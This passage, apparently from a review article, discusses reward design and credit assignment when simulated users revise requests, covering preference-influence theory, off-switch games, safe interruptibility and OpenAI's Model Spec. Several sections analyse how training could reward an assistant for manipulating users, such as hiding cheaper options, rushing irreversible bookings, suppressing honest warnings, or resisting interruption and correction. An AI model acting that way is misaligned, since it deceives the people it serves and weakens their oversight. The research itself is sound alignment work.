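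*MIMESIS* reports a more encouraging result for realistic users. Agents trained with its simulator averaged 29.5 across eight environments and nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The two findings are compatible because masking removes information the assistant needs, while a more realistic user may still supply it, but less conveniently. But the *MIMESIS* comparison replaces the whole simulator, so it can't show whether practice with revisions contributed to the gain.

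## Which version of the request should the reward count?

When a simulated user changes a request from Lisbon to Porto mid-conversation, the designer has to choose which request to score the assistant against. The score could use the first request as stated or the request in force at the end. It could also use each request for as long as it was in force, judging what the assistant did before the revision against Lisbon and what it did afterwards against Porto. If the simulated user's goal never changes, as in most current training, all three options give the same score.

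Most of the systems described so far, such as *MUA-RL*, score the agent against the user's final request, while *SEQUOR* scores each reply against the rules in force at the time.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat the same choice in a general theory of people whose preferences change. They write $\theta_t$ for a person's "cognitive state" at step $t$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. $R_{\theta}$ is the rating that a person in state $\theta$ would give to an action $a_t$ that turns situation $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}$. Over $H$ steps, the three targets are:

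$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Only the subscript of $\theta$ differs. The match with requests is loose, because a guest who switches to Porto after hearing that Lisbon is full may have the same tastes as before. But the designer faces the same choice whether the guest's tastes changed or only the guest's information.

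### The hotel booking under each target

Suppose the guest asks for Lisbon, and the assistant has one chance to book before the guest writes "make it Porto". Suppose also that a booking scores +1 if it is in the city the reward counts and −1 if it isn't, and that booking nothing scores 0.

| What the assistant does | First command | Final request | Each request while in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books Lisbon, then ignores the revision | 1 | −1 | 1 |
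| Books Lisbon, then books Porto | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stalls, then books Porto | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Books Porto before the guest mentions it | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Counting the first request rewards ignoring the revision, which is stale anchoring. Counting the final request penalises an assistant for booking Lisbon when the guest wanted Lisbon. This method also rewards stalling, and it rewards booking Porto on a guess just as highly. Only the method in the last column rewards doing what the guest asks at each point.

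Suppose the Lisbon room costs 420 euros for the three nights and the hotel gives no refunds. If the room were refundable, the assistant could cancel it, and a verifier that checks only the final bookings would find just the room in Porto. Here the Lisbon booking stays in the database. If the verifier accepts only the Porto booking, the assistant fails because it booked promptly when asked, and training will push it to delay bookings. Some delay before an irreversible payment is sensible, but a guest who wants the last room in Lisbon needs the assistant to book it immediately.

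Counting each request while it was in force has a different weakness, because it gives the top score to an assistant that books Porto without mentioning the 420 euros and leaves the guest paying for two rooms. A better assistant would point out that the hotel gives no refunds and ask whether the guest still wants to switch. A designer could encourage this by deducting 2 points for any loss that the guest has not accepted. Booking Porto without a warning would then score 0. An assistant that warned the guest first would score 2 if the guest still chose Porto and 1 if the guest kept Lisbon.

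### When the assistant can influence the request

The warning about the refund may change what the guest wants, and this kind of influence is the main difficulty in Carroll and colleagues' theory. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of behaving is best by the standards of every state the person could reach. The hotel example is normatively ambiguous because the best behaviour under the Lisbon request is among the worst under the Porto request.

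In the paper's central example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, but would want more once he believed them. Under the real-time target, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one +100, so the total for converting Bob is positive from the third step on. Under the final target, his original objection never counts, so the total is positive after a single step.

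The initial target protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer and later has doubts, it rewards the system for drawing him back in, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. It can also make people miserable by pursuing an old ambition. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike being one. An AI system that counts only his original wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every further step at −10.

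Existing systems resemble these toy cases. Carroll and colleagues liken click-maximising recommender systems to the real-time target, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They liken standard reinforcement learning from human feedback to the final target, because people judge a reply after reading it, so flattering them or hiding information can raise the rating. A grade at the end of a conversation with a simulated user has the same weakness if the assistant was able to influence the request used for grading.

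They also prove a general result for the real-time target in a simplified world where the user has two states and can move only from the first to the second. If the average reward per step after the move is higher than the best average available without it, the optimal policy over a long enough period is to cause the move. Shortening the period removes some incentives to influence the user but can create others. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead will favour clickbait because it doesn't account for the user's later loss of trust.

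Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. These are the other five:

| Objective | What counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | The preferences the person would have developed without the AI | Rules out helping people improve on them, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | Current preferences, provided the AI does not alter how they develop | May leave almost nothing the AI can do |
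| Myopic | The next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only one |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, first discards any policy that some version of the person would rate below inaction. It then picks one of the remaining policies that no alternative could improve on for one version without making it worse for another. In the hotel example, a booking in either Lisbon or Porto is worse than no booking under the request for the other city, so an assistant following this rule would gain nothing by booking. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they tried either permits bad influence or is too cautious. Their examples are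 small constructed models, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real users.

### A reward for discouraging revisions

The same problem arises in an ordinary training run if revisions make the task harder. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model succeeds in 90% of conversations when the request stays the same and 60% when the user revises it. The reward is 1 for satisfying the final request and 0 otherwise. If the user revises with probability $p$, the expected reward is

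$$0.9(1-p) + 0.6p = 0.9 - 0.3p$$

At $p = 0.5$, the expected reward is 0.75. If the model lowers $p$ to 0.1, its expected reward rises to 0.87, even though it handles revisions no better. To reach 0.87 with half the users still revising, it would have to raise its success rate after revisions from 60% to 84%, which may well be harder to learn than talking users out of changing their minds.

An assistant could lower $p$ by praising the Lisbon hotel too warmly, keeping quiet about cheaper rooms in Porto, or completing the booking before the guest has time to reconsider. It could also lower $p$ by asking better questions at the start or mentioning that the booking is non-refundable. The reward is the same for the manipulative and the helpful methods. When a revision makes the task easier, as when a guest gives up a price limit, the incentive reverses and training favours provoking revisions.

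Scoring each request for the period it was in force weakens the agent's incentive to discourage revisions but doesn't remove it. If the agent succeeds at 90% of first requests and 60% of revised ones, and each request counts for half the score, a revised conversation earns 0.75 on average. That is more than the 0.6 it would earn if only the revised request counted, but less than the 0.9 for a conversation with no revision.

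| Scoring and simulated user | Expected reward without discouragement | Expected reward with discouragement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final request, user reacts to the assistant | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Each request while in force, user reacts | 0.825 | 0.885 | 0.06 |
| Final request, revisions follow a fixed schedule | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The last row shows the advantage of scripted revisions. If a schedule decides that half the users will revise, the assistant's messages cannot change $p$, so it can earn more reward only by completing more tasks, including revised ones. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from the way a person's preferences would have developed had the AI done nothing. A fixed schedule rules out such departures through the design of the simulated user, whereas their constrained objective does so by restricting the policy.

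The designer gives up some realism in exchange. A scripted guest ignores what the assistant reports, so training does not reward the assistant for prompting a timely change. It also does not penalise the assistant for urging the guest to stay in Lisbon if the guest switches on schedule anyway. A model that already has this habit may therefore keep it. Real users do react, so the incentive to pressure them can return if developers later train the same model on real conversations.

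### Treating a revision as an interruption

Researchers studied a closely related problem before language models became assistants. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers a learning agent whose human operator sometimes presses a red button to stop a harmful sequence of actions. If the agent expects reward from finishing the sequence, it may learn to disable the button. The paper defines safe interruptibility so that the agent learns neither to prevent nor to seek interruptions.

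Whether an agent meets this condition depends on its learning rule. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates an action's value by assuming the agent will take the best available action next, so whatever the operator forces it to do instead does not affect the estimate. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the next action actually taken, so interruptions can distort what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa so. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, summarises the general remedy as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

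GRPO has no such protection built in, because it compares the scores of conversations that actually took place, including those a revision made harder. A designer could apply the remedy Yudkowsky describes by recording 0.9 for every conversation in which the guest revised. That would remove the reason to discourage revisions. But the assistant, unlike an interrupted robot that can return to its old goal, has to pursue a new one, and the model would learn nothing about finding a room in Porto.

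One compromise is to compare each conversation only with others that contain the same revision. In the illustration above, the designer would subtract 0.9 from the score of each unrevised conversation and 0.6 from that of each revised one. The model would then gain nothing on average by discouraging revisions, but it would still be rewarded for handling revised requests better. This method requires many conversations with each kind of revision. It also removes the credit for an honest warning that spares the guest a costly change.

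### Reasons to let the user overrule the assistant

An assistant with no incentive to resist correction may still have no reason to accept it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, provides such a reason in a model with one human and one robot. The robot can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

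Suppose the assistant is about to pay for the Lisbon room and estimates a 70% chance that the guest still wants it. The booking is worth 10 to the guest if they do and −20 if they don't. Paying at once has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$. If the assistant waits and the guest vetoes only unwanted bookings, the expected value is $0.7 \times 10 = 7$. If the assistant were certain that the guest wanted the room, waiting would add nothing.

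The advantage of waiting also depends on the human's judgement. If the guest approved or vetoed bookings by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 0.5 and the assistant would do better to pay at once. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also allow for a human who is not fully rational. They find that the AI will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

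If the reward counts only the first request, everything that matters is in the first message, and if that message is clear, later ones can only interfere with the task. If later requests count, the assistant remains uncertain about what it should do, so the user's next message is useful evidence. This is a strong argument for an assistant that follows its user's continuing instructions, including the instruction to stop.

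But the off-switch game assumes that the human's wishes are fixed, though unknown to the assistant. An assistant that can talk the guest into loving Lisbon can hand over the switch, knowing that the guest won't press it. Deference therefore doesn't solve the problem Carroll and colleagues raise. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to tasks with many steps. Its agent asks because of the rewards it has learned, not because of built-in uncertainty, so how well it defers depends on those rewards.

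### OpenAI's rules on earlier and later instructions

Developers also need a rule for deciding which request is in force. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), its public description of how its models should behave, gives one. A later message replaces an earlier instruction at the same level of authority if it contradicts the instruction, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards assuming the earlier context still applies. The rule therefore guards against both stale anchoring and over-updating.

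If two conflicting instructions have equal authority, the later one counts. Otherwise, the one with higher authority does. OpenAI's fixed rules have the most authority, followed by its system messages, instructions from the developer who built the application, the user's instructions, and default guidelines. If a travel company has told the model to sell only refundable rooms, a user's later request for a non-refundable one does not override that instruction. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it, so an instruction on a hotel's web page to book its sister hotel in Porto does not revise the user's request. The assistant's own messages have no authority either, so its earlier recommendation of a Lisbon hotel should not count as something the user asked for.

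OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged from the previous edition, with later commands still overwriting earlier ones at the same level. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the bounds set by both. Under a new section, the model should support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and voice any disagreement openly.

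Under the new edition, the model should also consider how a user might feel on reflection and raise the point where appropriate, for instance before the user sends an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. A reward for the final request alone conflicts with this, because in the table above it gave full marks for booking Porto before the guest had asked. Under another rule in the edition, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation, so a wasted 420 euros should matter in a practice conversation too.

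These rules describe what OpenAI wants and are not evidence of what its models do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the guidelines.

### Instructions meant to bind a later self

Letting later instructions override earlier ones works badly when the earlier instruction was meant to govern the later one. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Only the first-command target would have the assistant refuse. Under the other two, Alice's precaution fails the first time she needs it. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might also learn to soothe her worries about her health until she stopped asking for help.

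OpenAI's new edition takes a middle course in a similar case. A user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* explains that the model should ask one question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should order them without asking, since the rule wasn't meant to prevent such orders. Mowshowitz adds that a user who mentions the old rule while ordering the cake has already overridden it.

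Mowshowitz accepts this as a workable default but thinks users should be able to bind themselves more tightly, by making the restriction considerably harder to undo. He has a point, since one question is little protection against an impulse, and the user set the rule because they did not trust their judgement in such moments. But Alice may have a good reason she did not foresee for breaking the rule, such as being stranded at an airport that only has fast food. Training a model to hold users to their earlier word would also train it to refuse corrections, and it might then refuse them from users who never asked to be bound.

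A reward can accommodate either view if the record of the current request includes the conditions for lifting each instruction. The hotel guest might say at the start, "Don't let me spend more than 150 euros a night, even if I ask." The record would contain the limit and a requirement to confirm before exceeding it. If the guest later writes "this one at 190 looks lovely, book it", the assistant would earn credit for asking once and then following the answer. Confirmation would permit only that booking, so an assistant that dropped the limit for later bookings would be over-updating. If the guest had wanted a stricter safeguard, the record could require a day's delay instead of a confirmation.

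## How does a reward for the whole conversation reach the turn that earned it?

In most of the training described so far, the assistant gets one score when the conversation ends, and GRPO applies it to everything the assistant wrote. Suppose the hotel assistant first asks a useful question about the budget. After the guest writes "make it Porto", the assistant searches Lisbon again by mistake, then notices the error and books a room in Porto. The conversation scores 1, so training makes the question, the mistaken search and the correction all more likely. If every hotel in Porto had been full, the booking would have failed and training would have made all three less likely.

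Credit assignment means deciding how much of the conversation's reward each turn deserves. The studies below all use reinforcement learning, but their users rarely or never revise a request, so any conclusions about revisions are inferred.

### Good turns in failed conversations

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows how much harm a shared score can do. In one run, Qwen2.5-3B learned to solve maths problems with tools. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a comparison model without tools. It called tools about as often as before, but fewer of the calls worked.

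Models tend to call a tool again after a call fails, so failed rollouts contain more calls, and every call in a failed rollout gets negative credit, including those that worked. In a group with both successes and failures, the total credit for tool calls is negative whenever the failed rollouts contain more tool-call text per turn, even if most rollouts succeed. Giving longer rollouts more weight, as many training set-ups do, turned the total from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches. The proposed fix raises the credit of tool calls until their average is no longer negative, and adds two other forms of supervision. Together, these changes improved the 3B model's accuracy by 3.61 points across six benchmarks.

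These tasks had no user, but conversations with revisions could well follow the same pattern, because they need extra searches after the change and probably fail more often. Starting again in Porto would then appear mostly in failed rollouts, and the model would learn to do it less.

### What a turn deserves

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, defines the credit for an action as the difference it makes compared with a stated alternative:

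$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{action taken}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{alternative}]$$

Both averages start from the same situation, including whatever the transcript doesn't show. Zhang proves that transcripts alone aren't always enough to determine even the sign of $\Delta$.

The proof also applies to the hotel example. Suppose half of all guests are privately unsure about Lisbon, the assistant asks "Does it have to be Lisbon?" in exactly those conversations, and every conversation succeeds. The same transcripts could come from either of two cases. In the first, the unsure guests would have ended up with the wrong booking without the question, and the other guests would have been fine either way, so asking every guest instead of none would raise the success rate by 50 points. In the second, the unsure guests would have been fine without the question, but it would have led all the others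 to a wrong booking, so asking every guest would lower the success rate by 50 points.

The solution is to return to the moment before the question and continue the conversation both with and without it. This is possible only with a simulated guest, and the hidden goal and the hotel database must also return to their earlier state.

### Sampling the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, use simulated users in roughly this way. To score a reply $m_j$, they continue the conversation from that point several times and average the scores of the results:

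$$\text{MR}(m_j \mid t_j^h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{t_j^f}\left[R^*(t_j^h \cup \{m_j\} \cup t_j^f \mid g)\right]$$

Here $t_j^h$ is the conversation so far, $t_j^f$ is one possible continuation and $g$ is the user's hidden goal. The score $R^*$ is task success plus a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One possible reply immediately gives code that also removes punctuation and common words, on the assumption that the user wants this. Another asks what the user needs. A judge that rates only the immediate reply for helpfulness rates the code higher, but the averaged score is higher for the question because the conversations that follow it end with the right function.

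Sampling takes a lot of compute. Scoring ten replies with three two-turn continuations each would add 60 exchanges to a single conversation. Wu and colleagues limited how far ahead the simulation runs and found two turns a good compromise. Rewards based only on the immediate reply did worse on a document-writing task.

The best model for maths, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, solved 16.5% of problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model when prompted to ask questions. On coding, the pass rates were 13.0% and 11.0%. These gains are modest in absolute terms. In a study with 201 participants, the trained model also raised satisfaction by 17.6%, although one participant complained that it asked for information they had already given.

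Averaging over continuations should also work when users revise their requests. If a guest is equally likely to switch to Porto after either of two replies, the switch affects both averages without favouring either reply. But a two-turn simulation would not include a revision that comes later. Wu and colleagues also compare results with a fixed reference solution, so a designer would have to update that solution whenever the simulated guest changed the request.

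### Scoring turns and scoring conversations

The environments in *UserRL* reward partial progress during the conversation. Anyone training with them still has to choose what reward each turn should receive and how to combine the rewards into a score for the whole rollout.

One option for the whole rollout is a plain sum. The other gives less weight to later rewards:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j$$

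With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.90 if it arrives at turn 2 and 0.73 at turn 4. The table shows the average scores of two Qwen3 models across eight environments.

| Reward for each turn | Score for the whole rollout | 8B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every turn | Discounted | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Discounted sum of this and later rewards | Discounted | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| Its own reward, rescaled to between 0.5 and 1 | Discounted | 0.534 | 0.515 |
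| Same for every turn | Plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 |

Discounting the rollout's score helped more than any attempt to distinguish between turns, and treating all turns the same worked best. The researchers left out a fifth scheme, which credits each turn with only its own raw reward, because training with it collapsed. Under that scheme, a clarifying question earns nothing, even if the answer makes success possible later.

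The result may not carry over to other tasks. Bao and colleagues reran the *UserRL* method on ToolWOZ, masking each sentence in the user's replies with 40% probability. The method solved 59.1% of tasks with a 4B model, while ordinary GRPO solved 74.8%. The two runs started from different checkpoints, so the credit scheme may not explain the whole gap.

Discounting also lowers an assistant's reward when a user's revision delays the end of the task, even if the assistant handles the revision perfectly. If the assistant would have finished at turn 4 and the revision delays it to turn 6, its reward falls from 0.73 to 0.59.

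### A judge for every turn

Another approach is to have a language model grade each turn. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents* (Tan, Qu et al., 2025) describes a method called TARL, in which GPT-4.1 reads the finished conversation and the correct tool calls, then scores each turn. A turn gets 1 if it is correct, 0 if it has a minor problem or follows from an earlier error, and −1 if it contains a major error. Only one turn per conversation can receive −1, so the judge has to identify where the conversation went wrong.

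Completing the task earns 10 points, good turns add at most 5 more, and a major error subtracts 5. A flawless conversation therefore scores 15, and a failure with one major error scores between −5 and 0.

On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, GRPO alone reached 51.3% and GRPO with the judge reached 53.9%, a difference of three out of 115 tasks. Mixing maths problems into the training as well raised the result to 57.4%.

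Tan and colleagues tried attaching the judge's points for each turn to that turn, using PPO, an algorithm that can reward individual words. Training became unstable, and the model earned less reward than with PPO alone. Adding the points together and applying the total to the whole conversation worked better, so the successful version of TARL still gives a mistake and its repair the same credit. The judge helps by ranking conversations more finely, for example by separating a clean success from a messy one.

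Revisions would make judging harder. If the list of correct tool calls contains only the final booking in Porto, the judge may mark an earlier Lisbon booking as the major error, even though that booking was correct when it was made. The judge's input would need to show which request was in force at each turn.

### Reading the user's reaction

The user's next message is evidence about the turn before it, and the simulator has to generate that message anyway. *EIBench* (2026), which concerns emotional support, uses a simulator that updates the user's emotional state after every reply, and it reuses those changes as rewards for each turn.

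*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that reads whatever follows an action, such as a user's reply or an error message, and votes +1, 0 or −1 on that action. If the reply contains a correction, the judge also turns it into a written hint, and the model learns from what it would have written with the hint in view. With both votes and hints, the model took 10.3 sessions on average to adapt to simulated users with particular tastes in style, compared with 14.1 with votes alone and 29.7 with hints alone.

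Wang and colleagues treat a repeated query as a sign of dissatisfaction, which is reasonable when the request hasn't changed. But a judge could also classify "make it Porto" as a complaint about the Lisbon hotels. It might then generate a hint that the assistant should have looked in Porto from the start, which would train the assistant to guess revisions before users make them.

Zhao and colleagues develop the idea most fully in Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA). Their simulated user, which seldom revises its requests, writes each message with a label for what the user is doing, hidden from the assistant. After the rollout, FACA converts each label into a number $f$ and assigns that number to everything the assistant did between the previous user message and the labeled one.

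| User's reaction | Interpretation | $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms | Progress | +1 |
| Closes the conversation | Completion | +1 |
| Reveals a requested detail | The assistant drew out useful information | +1 |
| Is vague | Ambiguous | 0 |
| Invalid output | Malformed | 0 |
| Asks for clarification | Friction | −1 |
| Challenges the solution | The user objects to a proposal | −1 |
| Changes their mind | Friction over the goal, "possibly exogenous" | −1 |

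"Exogenous" here means that the cause may lie outside the conversation. A guest might switch to Porto because a friend has just phoned.

FACA then computes two advantages. For rollout $k$ with final reward $R_k$, the first is the usual GRPO advantage. The second compares the reaction at turn $q$ with the reactions at the same turn in the other rollouts:

$$A_k^{o} = \frac{R_k - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon} \qquad A_{k,q}^{p} = \frac{f_{k,q} - \mu_f(q)}{\sigma_f(q) + \epsilon}$$

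$$A_{k,q} = A_k^{o} + \lambda A_{k,q}^{p}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. If all the reactions at a turn are the same, the second term is zero.

The second term can provide a training signal even when the first can't. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, 39% of groups with the 8B model and 31% with the 14B model contained only successes or only failures, so the final score provided no signal for those groups.

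### What happens to a change of mind

For example, four rollouts of the hotel task might have final scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. After the assistant's second turn, the first guest confirms, the second changes their mind, the third confirms and the fourth challenges the proposal. The scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the reactions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

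| Rollout | Final score | Reaction | $A^{o}$ | $A^{p}$ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Confirms (+1) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | Changes their mind (−1) | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | Confirms (+1) | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | Challenges (−1) | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

This works as intended for rollout 4, because the guest objected and the booking failed. But the second turn of rollout 2 gets a third as much credit as the same turn in rollout 1, even though both conversations succeeded and the assistant may have done nothing to cause the change.

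The penalty for a change of mind grows as more of the other guests confirm. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, and seven guests confirm while one changes their mind. The lone −1 lies 2.65 standard deviations below the mean, which subtracts 1.32 points from the turn. Even if that conversation succeeded, the turn ends up with $1 - 1.32 = -0.32$, so training discourages it. In the logged run by Zhao and colleagues, positive reactions became more common during training, rising from 70% of reactions in the first third to 83% in the last.

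How much this matters depends on why the guest revised:

- If a script makes every guest switch at the same turn, all the reactions are −1 and the penalty disappears.
- If guests switch at random, the penalty falls on good and bad turns alike. It slows learning but favours no particular behaviour.
- If guests switch because the assistant truthfully reports that Lisbon is nearly full, the penalty keeps falling on honest reports, and the assistant has a reason to stop making them.

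A final score can already create an incentive to discourage revisions, and the last case adds to it. Zhao and colleagues' results can't show whether this happens in practice, because their simulated users rarely revise their requests. If users revised in most conversations, the same mapping would produce these penalties routinely.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that other labels can mislead too. The assistant earns +1 when a user supplies a detail it requested, even if the question was unnecessary, and a user may challenge a correct refusal. The third guest in the table confirmed a proposal in a conversation that failed.

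### Shifted and randomised reactions

FACA raised average success across nine task sets and three training runs from 34.7% to 40.6% with the 8B model and from 42.5% to 52.7% with the 14B model. Most of the gain came from telecom support, where users carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message often shows whether the instruction worked. On the other seven sets, the average gain was 2.7 points for the 8B model and only 0.4 points for the 14B model.

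Zhao and colleagues retrained the 8B model with altered signals to test whether the content of the reactions mattered. The telecom column averages two sets of tasks.

| Reaction signal | Weight $\lambda$ | Average success (%) | Telecom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the preceding turn | 0.5 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| Assigned to the preceding turn | 0.1 | 36.8 | 45.6 |
| None, final score only | 0 | 34.7 | 30.3 |
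| Shifted by one turn | 0.5 | 33.9 | 29.4 |
| Randomised | 0.5 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Reversed | −0.5 | 15.1 | 17.1 |

Shifting the reactions by one turn or randomising them removed the whole gain. This is good evidence that the gain depends on matching each reaction to the right turn, and that merely giving turns different credit doesn't help. Each row is a single run, but the three main FACA runs differed by less than two points, far less than the gap between the first row and the shifted or randomised ones.

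These tests alter all the labels together, so they don't show whether −1 is the right value for a change of mind. Changes of mind made up only about 2% of reactions, so that label could be badly wrong without affecting the averages much.

### Fairer credit for revisions

The obvious remedy, giving unprompted revisions a neutral 0 instead of −1, does not always help. It raises the second rollout's credit from 0.5 to 0.85 in the four-rollout example, but in the eight-rollout example the turn still gets −0.32. This is because FACA measures each reaction against the group, and a single 0 among seven +1s lies as many standard deviations below the mean as a single −1 does.

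Leaving the reaction out of the comparison would be better. The turn would then keep the credit from its final score, which is 1 in both examples, and the algorithm would compare the remaining reactions only with one another. The turn after the revision should still count. If the assistant finds a good hotel in Porto and the guest confirms, FACA gives that turn +1, which is local credit that a single final score can't provide.

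Excluding every revision would go too far, because the assistant causes some of them. For example, a guest may give up on Lisbon because the assistant missed half the available rooms. If the simulated user follows a script, the designer knows which changes were unprompted. If the user reacts to the assistant, the designer could replay the conversation from just before the disputed turn with several different replies, as Zhang's definition of credit suggests. If the guest switches to Porto about equally often whatever the assistant writes, the turn didn't cause the switch. Replaying takes many extra conversations, so it may be practical only for a sample.

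A revision can also make the rest of the task harder, which can lower the assistant's final score because of the guest's new request. STAGPO, the method from Bao and colleagues, removes part of this effect by comparing each turn with others that start from a similar situation, so the difficulty of the situation largely cancels out. But it identifies a situation by which details the assistant knows, not by their values, so it could group a search in Porto after a revision with a search in Lisbon without one. To separate them, a designer would have to add the current city, or at least a record of the revision, to the description of the situation. STAGPO also adds its comparison to the ordinary GRPO advantage instead of replacing it, so the assistant would still be penalized to some extent for the guest's revision.

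Written feedback avoids reducing a user's revision to a positive or negative score. In *MIMESIS*, a coaching model reads the simulated user's private thought and next message, then writes a short note on how the assistant could have improved its previous reply. A copy of the assistant is given the note and recalculates how likely each word of that reply is. Training reinforces the words that became more likely. It reinforces the other words less but never directly penalises them. This raised the average score across nine unfamiliar simulated users from 29.5 to 31.1.

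If the guest's thought is "Lisbon costs more than I expected", the note might advise mentioning prices sooner, but a good coach would find nothing to correct if the thought is "my friend has just moved to Porto". *MIMESIS* trains its simulator to revise requests, so its agents encountered some revisions, but the comparison doesn't separate those conversations from the rest.

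## Can reinforcement learning make a model follow a user's corrections?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. They trained small models on maths problems that a user states wrongly and then corrects. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Single-Turn Anchors (RLSTA), raised accuracy on these problems by 5.5 to 15.3 points, depending on the model. Plain GRPO did almost as well. So reinforcement learning can help, at least when a program can check the answer and the user restates every condition correctly by the end.

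### Errors that begin in the model's own replies

Chen, Zhang and colleagues blame most failures in conversation on "contextual inertia", a tendency to carry earlier reasoning into a new answer even when it no longer applies. In one example, a user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy and supplies the details one at a time. Before hearing the price, the model makes up an assumption that insurance covers 80% of the bill. When the user gives the price, $125 an hour for 24 hours, the model calculates $3,000, deducts 80% and answers $600. The same habit could keep Lisbon hotels in an answer about Porto, although the therapy example isn't stale anchoring, since the user never mentioned insurance.

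GPT-4o rated how closely each final answer followed the reasoning of the reply before it, as a measure of how much the models reused earlier reasoning. Most pairs were very similar, and the ratings were about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. The models apparently reused both sound and faulty reasoning. But similarity alone isn't a fault, because two answers to the same problem should share steps.

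They then took wrong answers to problems that the model usually solved when given all the information at once, and asked GPT-4o what caused each error. It traced 70% to 90% of the errors to the model's earlier replies. The figure was over 70% for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5-mini. Some of the earlier replies contained a mistake that the model carried forward, while others were reasonable when written but became misleading once the user added information. These percentages come from one language model's reading of transcripts, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the attention experiments described earlier, which changed what a model could read and measured the effect.

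The models could often still find the right answer if they had several attempts at the final reply. Compared with a single prompt, accuracy on one attempt was over 20% lower in conversations that added information and 10% lower in conversations with corrections. When one success in eight attempts was enough, the losses shrank to less than 7% and about 2%. GRPO can therefore reinforce the successful answers.

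Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of an open-weight model, gives a rough formula for how fast this happens:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour, $L$ is the logarithm of its odds, $g$ is the reward advantage in standard deviations, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training set-up. The term $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 if a model follows corrections in half of its rollouts but about 0.02 if it follows them in one of fifty, so learning starts roughly 13 times more slowly in the second case. The formula isn't specific to corrections. A related equation, fitted to one run, predicted the reward gains in 318 runs fairly well (correlation 0.79).

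### Scoring an answer against the full request

RLSTA uses the model's own skill with complete prompts to judge its answers in conversation. For corrections, it works like this:

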